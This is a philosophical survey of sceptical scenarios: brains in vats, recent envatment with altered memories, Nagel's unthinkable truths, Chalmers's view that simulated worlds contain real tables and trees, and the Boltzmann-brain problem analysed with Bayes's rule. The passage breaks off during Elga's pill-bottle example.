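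Thorpe concludes that the sceptic faces a dilemma. If a scenario would make nearly all your beliefs false, it would also leave you without any contact with brains and vats, so you could not think about the scenario while you were in it. But if you could think about it while you were in it, you would have evidence that it is false.

The sceptic could also suppose that the operation happened earlier, when you had learned the word "brain" but did not yet know anything that counts against the scenario. Thorpe says there was no such time in his life, since he has many beliefs about how things were before he learned the word, such as that there was no sign then of technology that could put people in vats. He thinks his readers have many such beliefs too. But a child who has just learned what a brain is has no opinion about what neurosurgeons can do. Most adults form their beliefs about what surgeons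 could do during their childhood from things they read later, and a computer could have supplied all of that reading.

Thorpe and Wright seem to have noticed this gap, because they end their discussion with a scenario that exploits it. In *relatively recent envatment*, someone put your brain in the vat a few years ago, after you had a normal education. Since then, you have acquired every belief that counts against such an operation, either from illusory lessons or by direct programming. Thorpe and Wright leave it to the reader to decide whether this escapes the dilemma.

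### Altered memories

Briesen rejected the appeal to last week's evidence ten years before Thorpe published his defence of it. Suppose you remember some honest physicians telling you yesterday that brains in vats were still more than fifty years away. If scientists can simulate all your present experiences, they can presumably also give you a false memory of this conversation. Something similar already happens when you dream that there is an apple in front of you and that you talked to someone about it the day before.

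The sceptic is free to change her scenario, as Kraft does, even if Thorpe could correctly reply that his recent scenario is different because nobody tampers with memory in it. Kraft imagines an overpopulated planet whose inhabitants hold a lottery and put the losers' brains in vats. They think it would be cruel to let the losers know that they have lost, so they first use a training session to falsify all of each brain's memories of the world. Then they send the brain into space with a computer that gives it experiences exactly like yours. If you lost this lottery last year, you are wrong about surgery, economics and your childhood, and even about what brains look like (real ones might be blue and have eight lobes).

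Kraft's scenario seems to avoid both sides of Thorpe's dilemma. It leaves you no evidence against it, but you can still think about it, because your word "brain" traces back to your earlier contact with brains. The aliens distort your memories without replacing them. You may remember a New Year's party as your sixth birthday, but you are still remembering that party. Similarly, someone whose beliefs about Churchill all come from false memories can still have false beliefs about *Churchill*.

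There is some doubt about whether a distortion this large would leave the meanings of your words alone. One could require, following Williamson, that a causal link to a thing lets you refer to it only if you can also gain knowledge through that link. Kraft replies that a man with dementia can refer to his long-dead aunt by name after he has forgotten everything he knew about her. (What "tiger" would mean to an alien who had never met anything like a tiger is anybody's guess, but the scenario needs only "brain", "vat" and a few other words to keep their meanings.)

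Rinard's worry about memory applies here too. She argued that someone who doubts the whole past can no longer trust the long argument that led her to doubt it. Kraft tries to avoid this problem by leaving the victim's reasoning and short-term memory intact. Since the training ended last year, you can rely on your memory of an argument you worked through this morning. But if you doubt your memories of last year only because false memories would seem just like real ones, you should doubt your memories of this morning for the same reason. So I think Kraft's sceptic can state her hypothesis without undermining herself, but she still has to explain why she trusts her memories of this morning and not those of last year.

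Briesen argued against the recent sceptic that recent envatment is a worse explanation of your experiences than the ordinary one, an idea he takes from David Chalmers. The sceptic has to explain your experiences before the operation in the ordinary way and those after it by a computer. The ordinary view also needs a second explanation, for hallucinations, but the sceptic needs that one too, which makes three.

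Why should the simpler explanation be more likely to be true? Let $A$ be everything the ordinary explanation assumes, and let $C$ be the further assumption that a computer recently took over. Briesen points out that adding an uncertain assumption lowers the probability, so $P(A \wedge C) < P(A)$. This is correct, but $A$ on its own is compatible with the computer. The ordinary view also says that no computer took over, so the right comparison is

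$$P(A \wedge \neg C) > P(A \wedge C) \quad \text{if and only if} \quad P(C \mid A) < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

$C$ must therefore be less likely than not, given $A$, and not merely uncertain. The sceptic asks us to show this. Briesen sees that his two explanations are compatible as they stand, so he adds to each a clause saying that nothing further is needed to explain our experiences. He then assumes that the sceptic's clause is no more probable than the ordinary one, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. We would normally call $C$ very unlikely because of what we know about surgeons and computers, but Kraft's sceptic does not let us rely on that knowledge. She also does not accept $A$, because she thinks your early life took place on another planet.

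I think Thorpe's dilemma holds for any scenario that does not alter memory, so Christensen was wrong about the plain version of recent envatment. When memories are altered, his claim that the two threats are equal looks right. The alien lottery is no more absurd than a vat that came into existence by cosmic coincidence.

### Leaving out the brain and the vat

In *Could We be Brains in a Vat?* (1984), Peter Smith reports that people were about equally divided between thinking Putnam obviously right and thinking him obviously wrong. He thinks the second group never cared much about vats. They took the vat as a model of a predicament that we could be in without being brains in the kind of vat we know about. In *Brains In Vats?* (2019), Baumann also considers the scenario's details unimportant, but he concludes that envatment, the loss of the body, the strange causes of belief and the systematic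 deception do not help the sceptic's argument, alone or together.

A sceptic who wants to keep only the predicament can describe it as Thorpe and Wright do in their *abstract scenario*: your experiences fit your beliefs about the world perfectly, but those beliefs are all false. This description uses only general concepts such as belief, experience and falsity. If the scenario were real, you would still have beliefs and experiences, so the causal constraint gives no reason to think you would lack these concepts.

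Here too the sceptic should say that "nearly all" of your beliefs are false. If all of them were false, including your separate beliefs that your kitchen contains no elephant, no walrus and no brass band, then your kitchen would contain all three.

Thorpe and Wright's main objection is that the abstract scenario doesn't explain anything. The vat hypothesis threatens your beliefs because it is a rival explanation of your experiences. In the abstract scenario, you have the same experiences and the usual explanation is wrong, but there is no rival explanation.

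They compare it to a murder inquiry. Jon's fingerprints are on the knife, he has no alibi, and a witness saw someone like him leaving the scene. One of your officers says that perhaps Jon didn't do it. Another points out that Jon has an identical twin who had access to the knife, also stood to gain from the death, and wanted to incriminate his brother. Only the second officer has given you a reason to keep the case open.

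This seems right about Jon, but you can sometimes have good reason to doubt an explanation without having a better one. After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unseen planet, Vulcan. Someone who replied in 1860 that the cause was probably something nobody had thought of would have been right, despite offering no explanation. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained the oddity. But the doubter would have needed a reason, such as astronomers' failure to find Vulcan. The abstract scenario gives you no such reason to doubt that trees cause your experiences of trees.

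Thorpe and Wright use these failures to derive three requirements for a successful sceptical scenario. You must have the concepts to describe it even if you are in it, it must deprive you of the evidence you would use against it, and it must offer some explanation of your experiences. The table applies these requirements to their three scenarios, to Kraft's, and to Descartes's demon.

| Scenario | Could its victim describe it? | Does it remove the evidence against it? | Does it explain the victim's experiences? |
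|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong vat | No, if the causal constraint holds | Yes | Yes |
| Recent envatment | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recent envatment with altered memories | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Abstract scenario | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lifelong deception by a demon | Probably | Yes | Barely |

The demon does better than one might expect. His victim has a mind and knows what it is like to intend something and to imagine something, so she can describe him as a much more powerful mind that causes her experiences on purpose. The causal constraint allows reference by description, as it did with Neptune, and here the description uses only things the victim has encountered in herself. The weak point is the explanation, since nobody can say how the demon does it. (Whether a lifelong victim's beliefs about trees would really be false is disputed, both for a demon and for a vat.)

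Outside observers might also help a lifelong brain in a vat to think that it is in one. Button imagines a planet called Vat Earth, where there are only brains in vats and visitors from Earth who look at them through the glass. One of the brains thinks that if anyone is watching, it would like them to judge its words by their language. Button says he boggles at the question of whether the brain has now managed to think that it is in a vat. Thorpe replies that the sceptic must answer this question before she can use the case, and that she needs a controversial theory of what it takes to have a concept to answer it, whereas her original argument relied only on a few simple principles about knowledge.

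### Truths you could not think

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel accepts Putnam's argument for the sake of discussion and concludes only that he must state his doubt differently. Instead of saying that perhaps he is a brain in a vat, he must say that perhaps he cannot even think the truth about what he is, because he lacks the concepts and his circumstances prevent him from acquiring them. He adds, "If this doesn't qualify as skepticism, I don't know what does" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

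This doubt seems to survive Putnam's argument, which shows a sentence to be self-refuting only if a lifelong brain in a vat could not say it truly. If such a brain said what Nagel says, it would be right, at least if its words "truth" and "concept" mean what ours do.

The doubt is also different, because Nagel's victim may have mostly true beliefs and still not know the most important facts about her situation, whereas in the abstract scenario your beliefs are false. Thorpe and Wright call this condition "Cosmic Ignorance" to distinguish it from massive error.

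Putnam replied to a similar suggestion of Wright's in 1994. He asked what this predicament was supposed to be like, and argued that any description of it would need concepts such as cause, space or fundamental law. In his view, a brain in a vat would lack these concepts, and we have them only because we are *not* in a predicament like the brain's. If he is right, a sceptic who uses these concepts to explain her worry gives evidence against it.

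Thorpe and Wright think she needs to say very little. On their minimal version, our relation to certain states of affairs prevents us from referring to the objects and properties involved, and so from thinking true thoughts about them, although those states of affairs would matter enormously to us if we could know of them. Stating this requires concepts from logic, the concept of a thinker who knows things, some idea of how words come to refer, and the idea that something matters. It is hard to apply a causal test to concepts like these, just as it is to numbers, though Thorpe and Wright do not claim to have proved that Putnam has no answer.

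### What learning Danish shows

Ebbs gave an externalist reply to Nagel's worry in 1992. He thinks that to make sense of the worry, we have to suppose that someone could have thoughts as far beyond us as ours are beyond the brain in the vat. The nearest thing we know to acquiring new thoughts is learning a new language. If you learned Danish or Chinese, you would acquire some concepts you now lack, and some might surprise you. But Danish speakers live in the same world as you and have causal contact with many of the same kinds of things, so you have no reason to expect that learning their language would make you question all your current thoughts.

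According to Ebbs, to imagine truths wholly alien to us, we would have to imagine people who applied words to "objects" that we could not describe in terms of anything we can locate in space and time. He argues that we cannot make sense of such a practice if reference depends on causal contact. An externalist therefore cannot attach any content to the worry about such truths.

The first half of this argument is convincing. Our experience of other languages gives us no reason to suspect that we are in Nagel's predicament. The second half is harder to accept, because a lifelong brain in a vat could apparently make the same argument. It could take an evening class in the language it calls Danish and find that the other students seem to talk about the same trees and bicycles as it does. It could then conclude that it makes no sense to speak of truths wholly alien to its own language, even though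 we can state such truths by talking about its vat.

The vat is in space and time, right next to the brain, and the brain fails to refer to it only because the two are connected in the wrong way. If we are in a similar predicament, the things we cannot refer to could also be nearby and affect us. Ebbs can reply that "truth" and "language" may not mean the same when the brain uses them as when we do, and that we should start from our own beliefs rather than from the brain's position. That may justify us in ignoring the worry, but I don't think it shows that the worry has no content.

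In *The Limits of Realism*, Button (2013) uses a different argument to reach a conclusion like Ebbs's, and Thorpe counts him among those who say we should not worry about scenarios that we cannot entertain. Button's test for whether a sceptic deserves an answer is whether she can derive a conflict from things we already believe. This test gives another reason not to worry, even if the worry has content. He remarks that a hypothesis compatible with literally all our beliefs "would scarcely constitute a challenge". Nagel's hypothesis comes close to this, since you can believe that you have hands, that Paris is in France and that water is H₂O, and also believe that there are important truths you will never be able to think.

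I would therefore call what survives in Nagel's case humility, not scepticism about particular beliefs. "I have hands" does not entail "I can think every important truth about my situation", so the sceptic's three-line argument cannot use closure to move from your not knowing the second to your not knowing the first. A review of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books compares us to a dog, which cannot understand calculus, and suggests that a more advanced physics might need concepts we cannot grasp. That would not cast doubt on ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that there is milk in the fridge. Hofweber (2018) treats whether minds like ours can represent every aspect of reality as a question about how far metaphysics can succeed.

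Nagel might object that he had something worse in mind, a truth that would make us give up most of our beliefs if we could grasp it. But if this truth implies that most of our beliefs are false, we can already state the part that should worry us by saying just that. This is the abstract scenario again, and we still have no reason to believe it, nor does it explain our experiences. If the truth doesn't imply this, and doesn't undermine our claims to knowledge either, it could change what we think trees and hands ultimately are, but we would still be right that we have hands and that there are trees outside.

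## Would a lifelong brain in a vat or simulated mind be deceived?

Putnam thought that a lifelong brain in a vat might be right about the tree it believes is there, though it seems to be wrong about almost everything. It believes that it has hands and that there is a tree outside the window, but it has no hands and no window. On theories where its word "tree" refers to something like a feature of the program, he wrote, "the brain is right, not wrong" when it thinks "There is a tree in front of me", because that thought requires only the feature, and the machinery supplies it.

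*Veridicalism* is the view that the ordinary beliefs of a lifelong brain in a vat or simulated mind would mostly be true. If this is right, the classical vat scenario is not a hypothesis of total deception. There could be a tree in front of me even though I am in a vat, so the sceptic can no longer use closure to argue that I don't know there is a tree because I don't know whether I am in a vat.

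Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* (2018), defends veridicalism but thinks Putnam's theory of reference is too weak to establish it. A causal connection can be necessary for reference without being sufficient. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance they called "phlogiston", and although the word had a regular causal connection with real chemical changes, it referred to nothing. The same may be true of the brain's word "tree". Externalism also covers only some words. "Water" can refer to different liquids on different planets, but it is hard to tell a similar story about "three", "see" or "philosopher", so externalism cannot show that the brain is right when it thinks it sees three philosophers.

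### What it takes for there to be a tree

Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, argues that if someone who has always been connected to a computer simulation finds this out, she should conclude that her table consists of bits, not that she has no table. On his view, the electrons in her universe consist of bits, somebody outside that universe created it, and her mind lies outside physical space but interacts with her body, much as Descartes believed. Discovering the same about our own universe would surprise many people, but it would not show that there are no tables.

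An opponent will say that her world contains the bits but no table. To answer this, Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, summarises an argument about photons from his 2022 book. Applied to trees, it becomes:

1. Trees are whatever plays the tree role.
2. If I have always been in a simulation, certain data structures play the tree role.
3. So if I have always been in a simulation, trees are data structures.

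The tree role includes growing from seed, dropping leaves, burning, holding up a swing and causing experiences of trees. Bouwsma's Tom thought that flowers only had to pass the tests of his senses. Chalmers requires more than that, and thinks the idea of an illusion that nobody could ever discover makes perfect sense. In a simulation of a whole world, the data structure for a tree keeps interacting with the one for the soil when nobody is looking. Tom's genius destroyed everything and preserved only the appearances, so he may have left nothing that keeps interacting unobserved.

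Line 1 belongs to a more general view called *structuralism*. It says that claims about the physical world are equivalent to claims about a pattern of causes and effects, including effects on our experiences. Take the claim that an object with a mass of two kilograms is three metres from me. Let $R_1$ describe the role of mass (roughly, making things hard to accelerate, responding to gravity and causing experiences of heaviness), and let $R_2$ describe the role of distance. The claim then becomes

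$$\exists x\,\exists \phi\,\exists \psi\,\big(R_1(\phi) \wedge R_2(\psi) \wedge \phi(x)=2 \wedge \psi(x,\text{me})=3\big).$$

The formula means that some quantity $\phi$ plays the mass role, some quantity $\psi$ plays the distance role, and some object has a $\phi$ value of 2 and a $\psi$ value of 3 relative to me. It does not specify what these quantities are in themselves, so in a simulation they could be numbers that a program stores and updates.

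The roles have to include causes. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that any sufficiently large collection of things stands in *some* relations with the right mathematical pattern, so if the pattern alone were enough, a heap of sand would count as a forest. Chalmers therefore requires reasonably natural properties that affect one another and our experiences. He thinks a detailed simulation meets this requirement, because the computer's states affect one another in the same pattern as the things they simulate.

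The data structure that is the tree causes the experience of the tree, whereas the hands that the demon dangled in front of his victim did not cause the victim's experience of hands. The belief about the tree is therefore not true merely by luck. Chalmers has argued only that such beliefs would be true, but he is inclined to think that they would be knowledge if ours are.

### Saying truly that one is simulated

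If structure is all that matters, a perfect simulation of the Empire State Building would seem to have the same mass as the real building, 331 million kilograms, even though it might run on circuits that weigh a few grams. Chalmers replies that "mass" refers to the property that plays the mass role *for us*. If we are not in a simulation, that property is not digital, and a simulated building in somebody's computer doesn't have it. If we are in a simulation, mass has always been a digital property, and the Empire State Building has a mass of 331 million kilograms.

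The notation used earlier for Putnam's argument shows the difference. Let $V(u,w)$ now be the truth value, in world $w$, of "There is a tree in front of me" as speakers in $u$ mean it, with bodies in $E$ and brains in a vat in $B$ as before. For someone having the usual experience of a tree, with a real tree in front of her in $E$:

$$V(E,E)=\text{true}, \qquad V(E,B)=\text{false}, \qquad V(B,B)=\text{true}$$

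These values are the opposite of those for "I am a brain in a vat". To find out what would be true if we are *in fact* in $B$, we need the third value, not what we can truly say about somebody else's vat from outside. From outside, we can truly say that there is no tree in front of the brain, which makes it natural to think that we would have no trees either if we were in a vat.

Chalmers does not need Putnam's causal constraint to get this result. He asks what our words require of the world and whether a simulation would meet those requirements. Someone who rejects externalism could say that "tree" refers to the role itself and so means the same inside and outside the simulation. The beliefs would still be true.

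Some words, such as "computer", seem to refer to roles. A computer is anything whose parts interact in a certain pattern, whether they are silicon chips, brass wheels or something that exists only in another universe. If a simulated person has used simulated computers, her word "computer" therefore also applies to the machine running her world, and she is right if she says "I am in a computer simulation". Chalmers distinguishes "the Matrix", which names the particular system in a film, from "a matrix", which he uses for any computer simulation of a world. You can rule out being in the Matrix, since it belongs to a film made in your own world, but this does not rule out being in a matrix.

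So "I am in a simulation" does not refute itself, and neither does a suitably general version of the vat hypothesis, such as "my mind gets its inputs from a simulation". A problem arises if the sceptic adds that the simulation deceives me. If structuralism is true, "I am in a complete simulation and there are no trees" is incoherent, because the simulation would contain everything that the existence of trees requires.

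It takes a good deal of philosophy to see this, and most people have never done any. Chalmers argues that they can still know that there are trees. Similarly, the negation of a difficult logical theorem entails every proposition, including "there are no trees", but you can know that there are trees without being able to prove the theorem. He allows that someone who has considered the sceptic's hypothesis, and wrongly thinks it coherent, may still have a problem.

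### Four beliefs at a kitchen table

Suppose Nadia has spent her whole life in a simulation. She is sitting at her kitchen table with her friend Ruth, reading about dinosaurs. In a complete version of the simulation, the program started from the Big Bang and tracks every particle, and everyone in it is conscious. In a partial version, the program started from the year 1900 with the fossils already in the ground, it simulates distant places only when someone goes there, and Ruth is a program that behaves like a person but has no mind.

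| Nadia's belief | Complete simulation | Economical simulation |
|---|---|---|
| There is a table in front of me | True | True |
| Ruth is enjoying her tea | True | False |
| Dinosaurs lived millions of years ago | True | False |
| Nothing exists beyond the universe we observe | False | False |

The table exists in both versions because something holds up the cups, resists a push and causes Nadia's experiences of a table. If the economical program leaves out microscopic detail, she is wrong that the table contains electrons, but it is still a table. Dinosaurs existed if the program ran through the period when they lived, but not if it started with their bones already in place. Ruth enjoys her tea only if there is a mind behind her behaviour. That mind could belong to another brain connected to the same simulation, or it could come from the program itself, if running the right program is enough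 for consciousness.

The last belief is false in both versions because the computer and its surroundings lie outside the universe that Nadia observes. It is a *negative* belief, a belief that something does not exist. A *positive* belief, such as the belief that there is a table, could not be true in an empty world. Chalmers limits his argument to positive claims about the physical world because a simulation has all the structure of the world it copies, plus some extra structure.

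Many of Nadia's negative beliefs are still true. If she thinks there is no elephant in her kitchen, she is right, because the program has put no simulated elephant there. The simulation could make false only those negative beliefs that are about things she cannot observe, or that deny any hidden structure beneath what she observes.

### Is there any space in a computer?

Nadia believes that her cup is ten centimetres from the edge of the table. But the data for the cup and the data for the edge may be on different disks, and there may be no ten-centimetre gap anywhere in the machine. Jonathan Vogel argues in *Space, Structuralism, and Skepticism* (2019) that structure alone is not enough for space. According to Chalmers, Vogel also holds that simulated space differs in structure from real space, partly because it is less fundamental and has different causal connections. For instance, a simulated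 cup affects a simulated table only through a central processor.

Chalmers answers that we could discover any of these things about the ordinary world. Physicists might find that distance depends on something more basic, that the laws of nature have exceptions, or that a god transmits every effect. We would still say that some things are ten centimetres apart, so our ordinary claims about distance are compatible with these possibilities. A theoretical claim such as "space is fundamental" would be false in a simulation, but few people have an opinion about that in everyday life.

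Terry Horgan objects that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, and that nothing in a brain's vat has those properties in the arrangement the brain perceives. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024), partly agrees and compares space to colour. An apple looks as if a simple quality of redness covers its surface. Science suggests that apples have no such quality, but they are still red because they have whatever property normally causes experiences of red. Similarly, space seems to be a single fixed container for everything, and although relativity implies that there is no such container, Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall. If our ordinary beliefs did require the simple kind of space, they would already be false, whether or not we were in a simulation.

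Horgan accepts much of this account for colour but thinks that space is the way it seems. His objection is reasonable, because relativity changes what distance is but Nadia's cup is still near her hand in a sense most people would recognise, whereas in a computer "near" could depend on which numbers the program compares. But some physicists take seriously the idea that space arises from something that is not spatial. If they are right, hardly anyone would say that there had never been any kitchens. This seems the best evidence that our idea of space requires as little as Chalmers says.

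Christopher Peacocke's objection concerns the space role. He imagines a world with two dimensions of space in which sounds can move up and down in pitch, and affect each other only if they are close in pitch. Pitch then plays part of the role of a third dimension, but it isn't space. Chalmers instead supposes that *our* world is like this, and that differences in pitch have always caused our experiences of height. He thinks we would then say we had discovered what height is. He is less sure what to say if pitch plays no part in our experience of space, so his account works best if the space role includes causing spatial experiences.

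This could be called circular, because Peacocke thinks we can explain what a spatial experience is only by mentioning space. Chalmers answers that the experience presents the simple kind of space, which nothing has, and that ordinary space is whatever normally causes such experiences. He also thinks that, even without this distinction, we can recognise a spatial experience well enough to ask what causes it.

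Gaultier (2025), in *Veridicalism, Everyday Beliefs and Theoretical Beliefs*, is unconvinced by Chalmers's central claim that we could be wrong about the fundamental nature of the things around us without our everyday beliefs being false. Whether Chalmers is right does depend largely on how much our everyday beliefs include. If Nadia's belief in the table includes the thought that it would still be there if every computer stopped, part of her belief is false. But she could give up that part and keep the rest, as people did when they learned that tables are mostly empty space.

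### Friends without minds

In *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat* (2023), Grace Helton imagines a simulation in which everyone you meet is produced by a vast look-up table that pairs every situation with a convincing response. She calls these characters "faux-folk". They talk and weep like people, but she thinks they have no more mental life than a toaster.

Helton grants for the sake of argument that structure is enough to make something a train. If something runs on tracks and carries passengers, it is reasonable to call it a train whatever it is made of. But if this outwardly observable structure were also enough for joy, a look-up table with the right behaviour would feel joy, and she thinks it plainly would not. Such structure is not enough even for functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, because a plausible functionalism includes a state's effects on other mental states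 as well as on behaviour.

The damage does not stop at beliefs about friends. Elections, religions, artistic movements and wars all depend on what people think and want. If Nadia's world contains no minds but hers, she may be right that pieces of paper went into boxes and wrong that anybody chose a government. The classical vat scenario is in danger of being like this, because it contains only one brain. (In Putnam's own version, each brain at least has company.)

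Chalmers is a structuralist about the physical world but not about consciousness, and he never claimed that structure guarantees other minds. In *The Simulation Hypothesis* he agrees that a world in which nobody else was conscious would be very bad. He looks elsewhere for evidence of other minds, for example by inferring general laws from the connection between your own brain and your own experience. He also doubts that anyone could build Helton's look-up tables, because the number of possible situations grows too fast.

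He adds that lonely simulations could be common yet contain few people. Suppose a million simulations have one conscious inhabitant each, and a single simulation has a billion. The shared simulation then contains a thousand times as many conscious people as all the lonely ones combined. This weakens the inference from "most simulations are lonely" to "if I am simulated, I am probably alone", though it does not show that your friends are conscious.

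In *Chalmers v Chalmers*, Stoljar argues that Chalmers cannot combine this structuralism with his dualism, on which consciousness is over and above the physical. One difficulty involves a world that dualists often appeal to, which is physically just like ours but has no experience. If part of being space is causing spatial experiences, that world would have no space, so it would not be physically like ours. In *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, Chalmers replies that there is no tension between the two views as people usually understand them.

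### What the simulated person cannot find out

In *Are we living in a computer simulation?* (2026), Wolfgang Schwarz is unconvinced by Chalmers's arguments but unsure that their conclusion is false, so he asks what follows if Chalmers is right about tables and trees. Even then, a simulated person would go wrong when she used her methods to conclude that certain things do not exist. Schwarz cannot rule out that the café where he is writing is full of angels who never interact with ordinary matter, but he does not take the idea seriously. We dismiss countless other hidden things in the same way. If Nadia dismisses hidden computers too, she is wrong, although she has reasoned as well as anyone could.

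He suggests Chalmers could reply that good reasoning might include estimating how many people with experiences like Nadia's are simulated. If the estimate is high, good reasoning would lead her to conclude that there is a hidden computer after all. Whether she may draw conclusions about her own case from such an estimate is a separate dispute, and Schwarz thinks she may not.

This objection identifies a real error, but one far short of total deception. People who have never wondered whether anything lies beyond the observable universe do not make it. Chalmers also points out that we could make the same error outside a simulation. Some cosmologists take seriously the idea that our universe came from a black hole in another one. If it did, anyone who thinks nothing exists beyond our universe is wrong about the extent of reality but still has true beliefs about the things in our universe.

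Nadia also does not know that her table is digital, which is the kind of ignorance that Avnur cited against Bouwsma's view. *The Skeptic and the Veridicalist* (Avnur 2023) describes it as not knowing what things are, as opposed to not knowing what there is. Chalmers regards it as normal for a creature with limited knowledge. The difference matters to whether Nadia is deceived, because not knowing what a table ultimately is does not make it false that there is one.

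### Deceptions that remain

A simulator could also lie about particular things. Susan Schneider's *Illusory world skepticism* (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that simulated objects are real, but argues that a deceptive AI might still be running our universe. That is a real possibility, but the extent of the deception would depend on what the AI does. If it planted a false fossil, fossil hunters would be wrong to think the animal had existed, though they would still be right that they were holding a stone. Chalmers had earlier compared creators who interfere in a simulation to a god who interferes in an ordinary world.

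Structuralism also doesn't help someone who was recently put in a vat, who is wrong about her present surroundings but right about much of her past. Chalmers thinks that if she and her simulation had instead both come into existence yesterday, with her memories already in place, she would be mostly right about the present and wrong about the past.

Chalmers finds only one clear case in which nearly all positive beliefs about the external world would be false. This is the Chaos Hypothesis, on which your experiences have no cause and resemble an orderly life only by an enormous coincidence. Nothing then plays the role of trees, so there are no trees. Structuralism can't be used to answer this hypothesis, and Chalmers instead rejects it because it leaves the regularity of experience completely unexplained. He had found it hard to reject the hypothesis of a lifelong simulation on the same grounds,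 because it explains experience rather well. But if a lifelong simulation would contain tables and trees, he no longer needs to rule it out to know that they exist.

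## Does believing you are a randomly formed brain destroy the evidence for it?

Nobody has any evidence for Chalmers's Chaos Hypothesis, but physics does give some reason to expect Boltzmann brains, which form by chance and would be nearly as badly deceived. From there it takes only two steps to conclude that you are probably one:

1. Cosmological evidence suggests that the universe will contain far more Boltzmann brains with exactly your experiences than people with them.
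2. If it will, you are almost certainly one of the brains.

### From the far future to your own case

According to the standard model of cosmology, space contains dark energy whose density never changes. If that is right, the universe will expand forever and become almost empty, but it will never be completely cold. Maggiani, in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*, puts its final temperature at about $2\times10^{-30}$ degrees above absolute zero. At any temperature above zero, particles move randomly, and very occasionally they fall into an arrangement that looks designed.

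Carroll estimates how often the arrangement would be a brain. A working brain needs at least about $6\times10^{23}$ protons and neutrons, and making that much matter would use up about $10^{66}$ particles of the faint remaining radiation. The chance of this is about $e^{-10^{66}}$, so small that it makes no practical difference whether one means the chance per second or per billion years. A universe that ended today would have contained practically no Boltzmann brains. If it lasted for $e^{10^{122}}$ seconds, they would far outnumber ordinary observers, even by Carroll's most generous estimate of $10^{124}$ ordinary observers.

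The standard model may not have this consequence. Carroll thinks empty space may settle into a quantum state in which nothing fluctuates, and space could also decay into some other form before any brain appeared. But Pittard reports in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge* that it is hard to build a plausible model that clearly avoids the problem.

Most Boltzmann brains would have jumbled experiences that no person ever has. But given enough time, chance will also produce brains with exactly your experiences, including your apparent memories, and these too will outnumber the people they resemble.

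Step 2 relies on the *indifference principle*, the rule that you should divide your credence equally among the beings in a world who have experiences exactly like yours. If you learn that there will be 1,000 such beings and that 999 of them are Boltzmann brains, your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain should be 0.999. Pittard repeats an argument for the principle from the philosopher David Builes. Scientists often prefer one theory to another because it is simpler or explains more, but "I am the person" and "I am the 412th brain" describe the same universe with the same contents, so neither can be simpler, and your experiences fit both. The principle applies only within a universe and does not determine how likely the universe is to be large.

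Someone who shares Williamson's view of evidence can reject step 2, because a person who sees her hands has evidence that no Boltzmann brain has. Maggiani points out that this helps less than it seems to, because a universe that produces brains by chance will also, much more rarely, produce whole galaxies with people in them. These people see their hands just as we do, but they are wrong about the distant past, so Williamson's view doesn't obviously protect what we think we know about the Big Bang.

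### A starting credence of zero

Many cosmologists dismiss models full of Boltzmann brains by arguing that in such a universe I would probably be a Boltzmann brain, and since I am not one, this is not such a universe. Carroll doesn't accept this argument. He imagines a scientist who detects the radiation left over from the Big Bang, waits a moment, and detects it again. She reasons that if her surroundings were a brief fluctuation, the radiation should have disappeared. But in a universe of random fluctuations, nearly everyone who seems to remember making this check is a fluctuation with a false memory of having waited. Any further check will have the same weakness.

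Carroll argues instead that belief in such a universe undermines itself, because it rests on memories of physics, and in that universe those memories would probably be random. He calls a theory like this *cognitively unstable*, meaning that it cannot be both true and justifiably believed.

Refusing to believe that you are a Boltzmann brain doesn't seem to help. If you are an ordinary person, you can trust your memories and what telescopes show. But this evidence suggests that the universe is large enough for Boltzmann brains to outnumber people like you, in which case the indifference principle implies that you are probably a Boltzmann brain. So you seem unable to settle on either answer.

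Carroll's remedy is to start with a credence in being a randomly formed brain so close to zero that no evidence could make up the difference. Maggiani describes two objections to this. One comes from Matthew Kotzen, who imagines conspirators who control all your evidence, including your evidence about them. You could never have good evidence for this theory, but it might explain your experiences well enough to deserve more than a negligible credence, so a theory can be unstable without being improbable.

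Elga raises the other objection. Suppose we build a machine that will create an enormous number of deceived simulated minds if, and only if, its sensors detect a nuclear war. If we must give practically no credence to any universe in which most observers are deceived, we should, implausibly, be confident that there will be no nuclear war, or that something will always stop us from building the machine. Carroll proposed his rule for random fluctuations, but his reason for it seems to apply to these simulated minds too.

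### The pill bottle

Elga thinks Carroll's rule is unnecessary because there is no instability to remove. He tests the reasoning on a case without cosmology. You swallow a pill from a bottle that you are fairly sure contains aspirin. You then look at the label, which appears to identify the pills as Labelscramble, a drug that makes people see a random drug description instead of what is really printed on a pill bottle.

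Suppose you read on a label that you have taken Labelscramble. If you have not taken it, you can trust your eyes, so you have reason to think that you have. If you have taken it, you cannot trust your eyes, so you seem to have no reason to think that you have. The problem with Boltzmann brains looks exactly the same.

To see what you should believe, we need *Bayes's rule*, which in its odds form is

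$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}.$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are rival hypotheses and $E$ is the evidence. The odds of $A$ against $B$ after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is on $A$ than on $B$. The probability of the evidence on a hypothesis is called the hypothesis's *likelihood*. Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024) give an example in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*. If the odds that you are a Boltzmann brain start at 1 to 100, your experiences would have to be 100 times more likely for a Boltzmann brain than for a person to make the odds even.

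The rule also explains why we shouldn't trust Elga's broken clock. The clock is equally likely to show 8:17 whatever the time is, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

Elga describes three versions of the pill case. The numbers here are invented.

In version 1, you are certain that Labelscramble is the only hallucinogen around, that the bottle is correctly labeled, and that your eyes are perfect unless you are drugged. Your credence that the pill is Labelscramble starts at 0.001. You have a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeming to read those words if it is, and no chance if it isn't. You should therefore become certain that you have taken Labelscramble.

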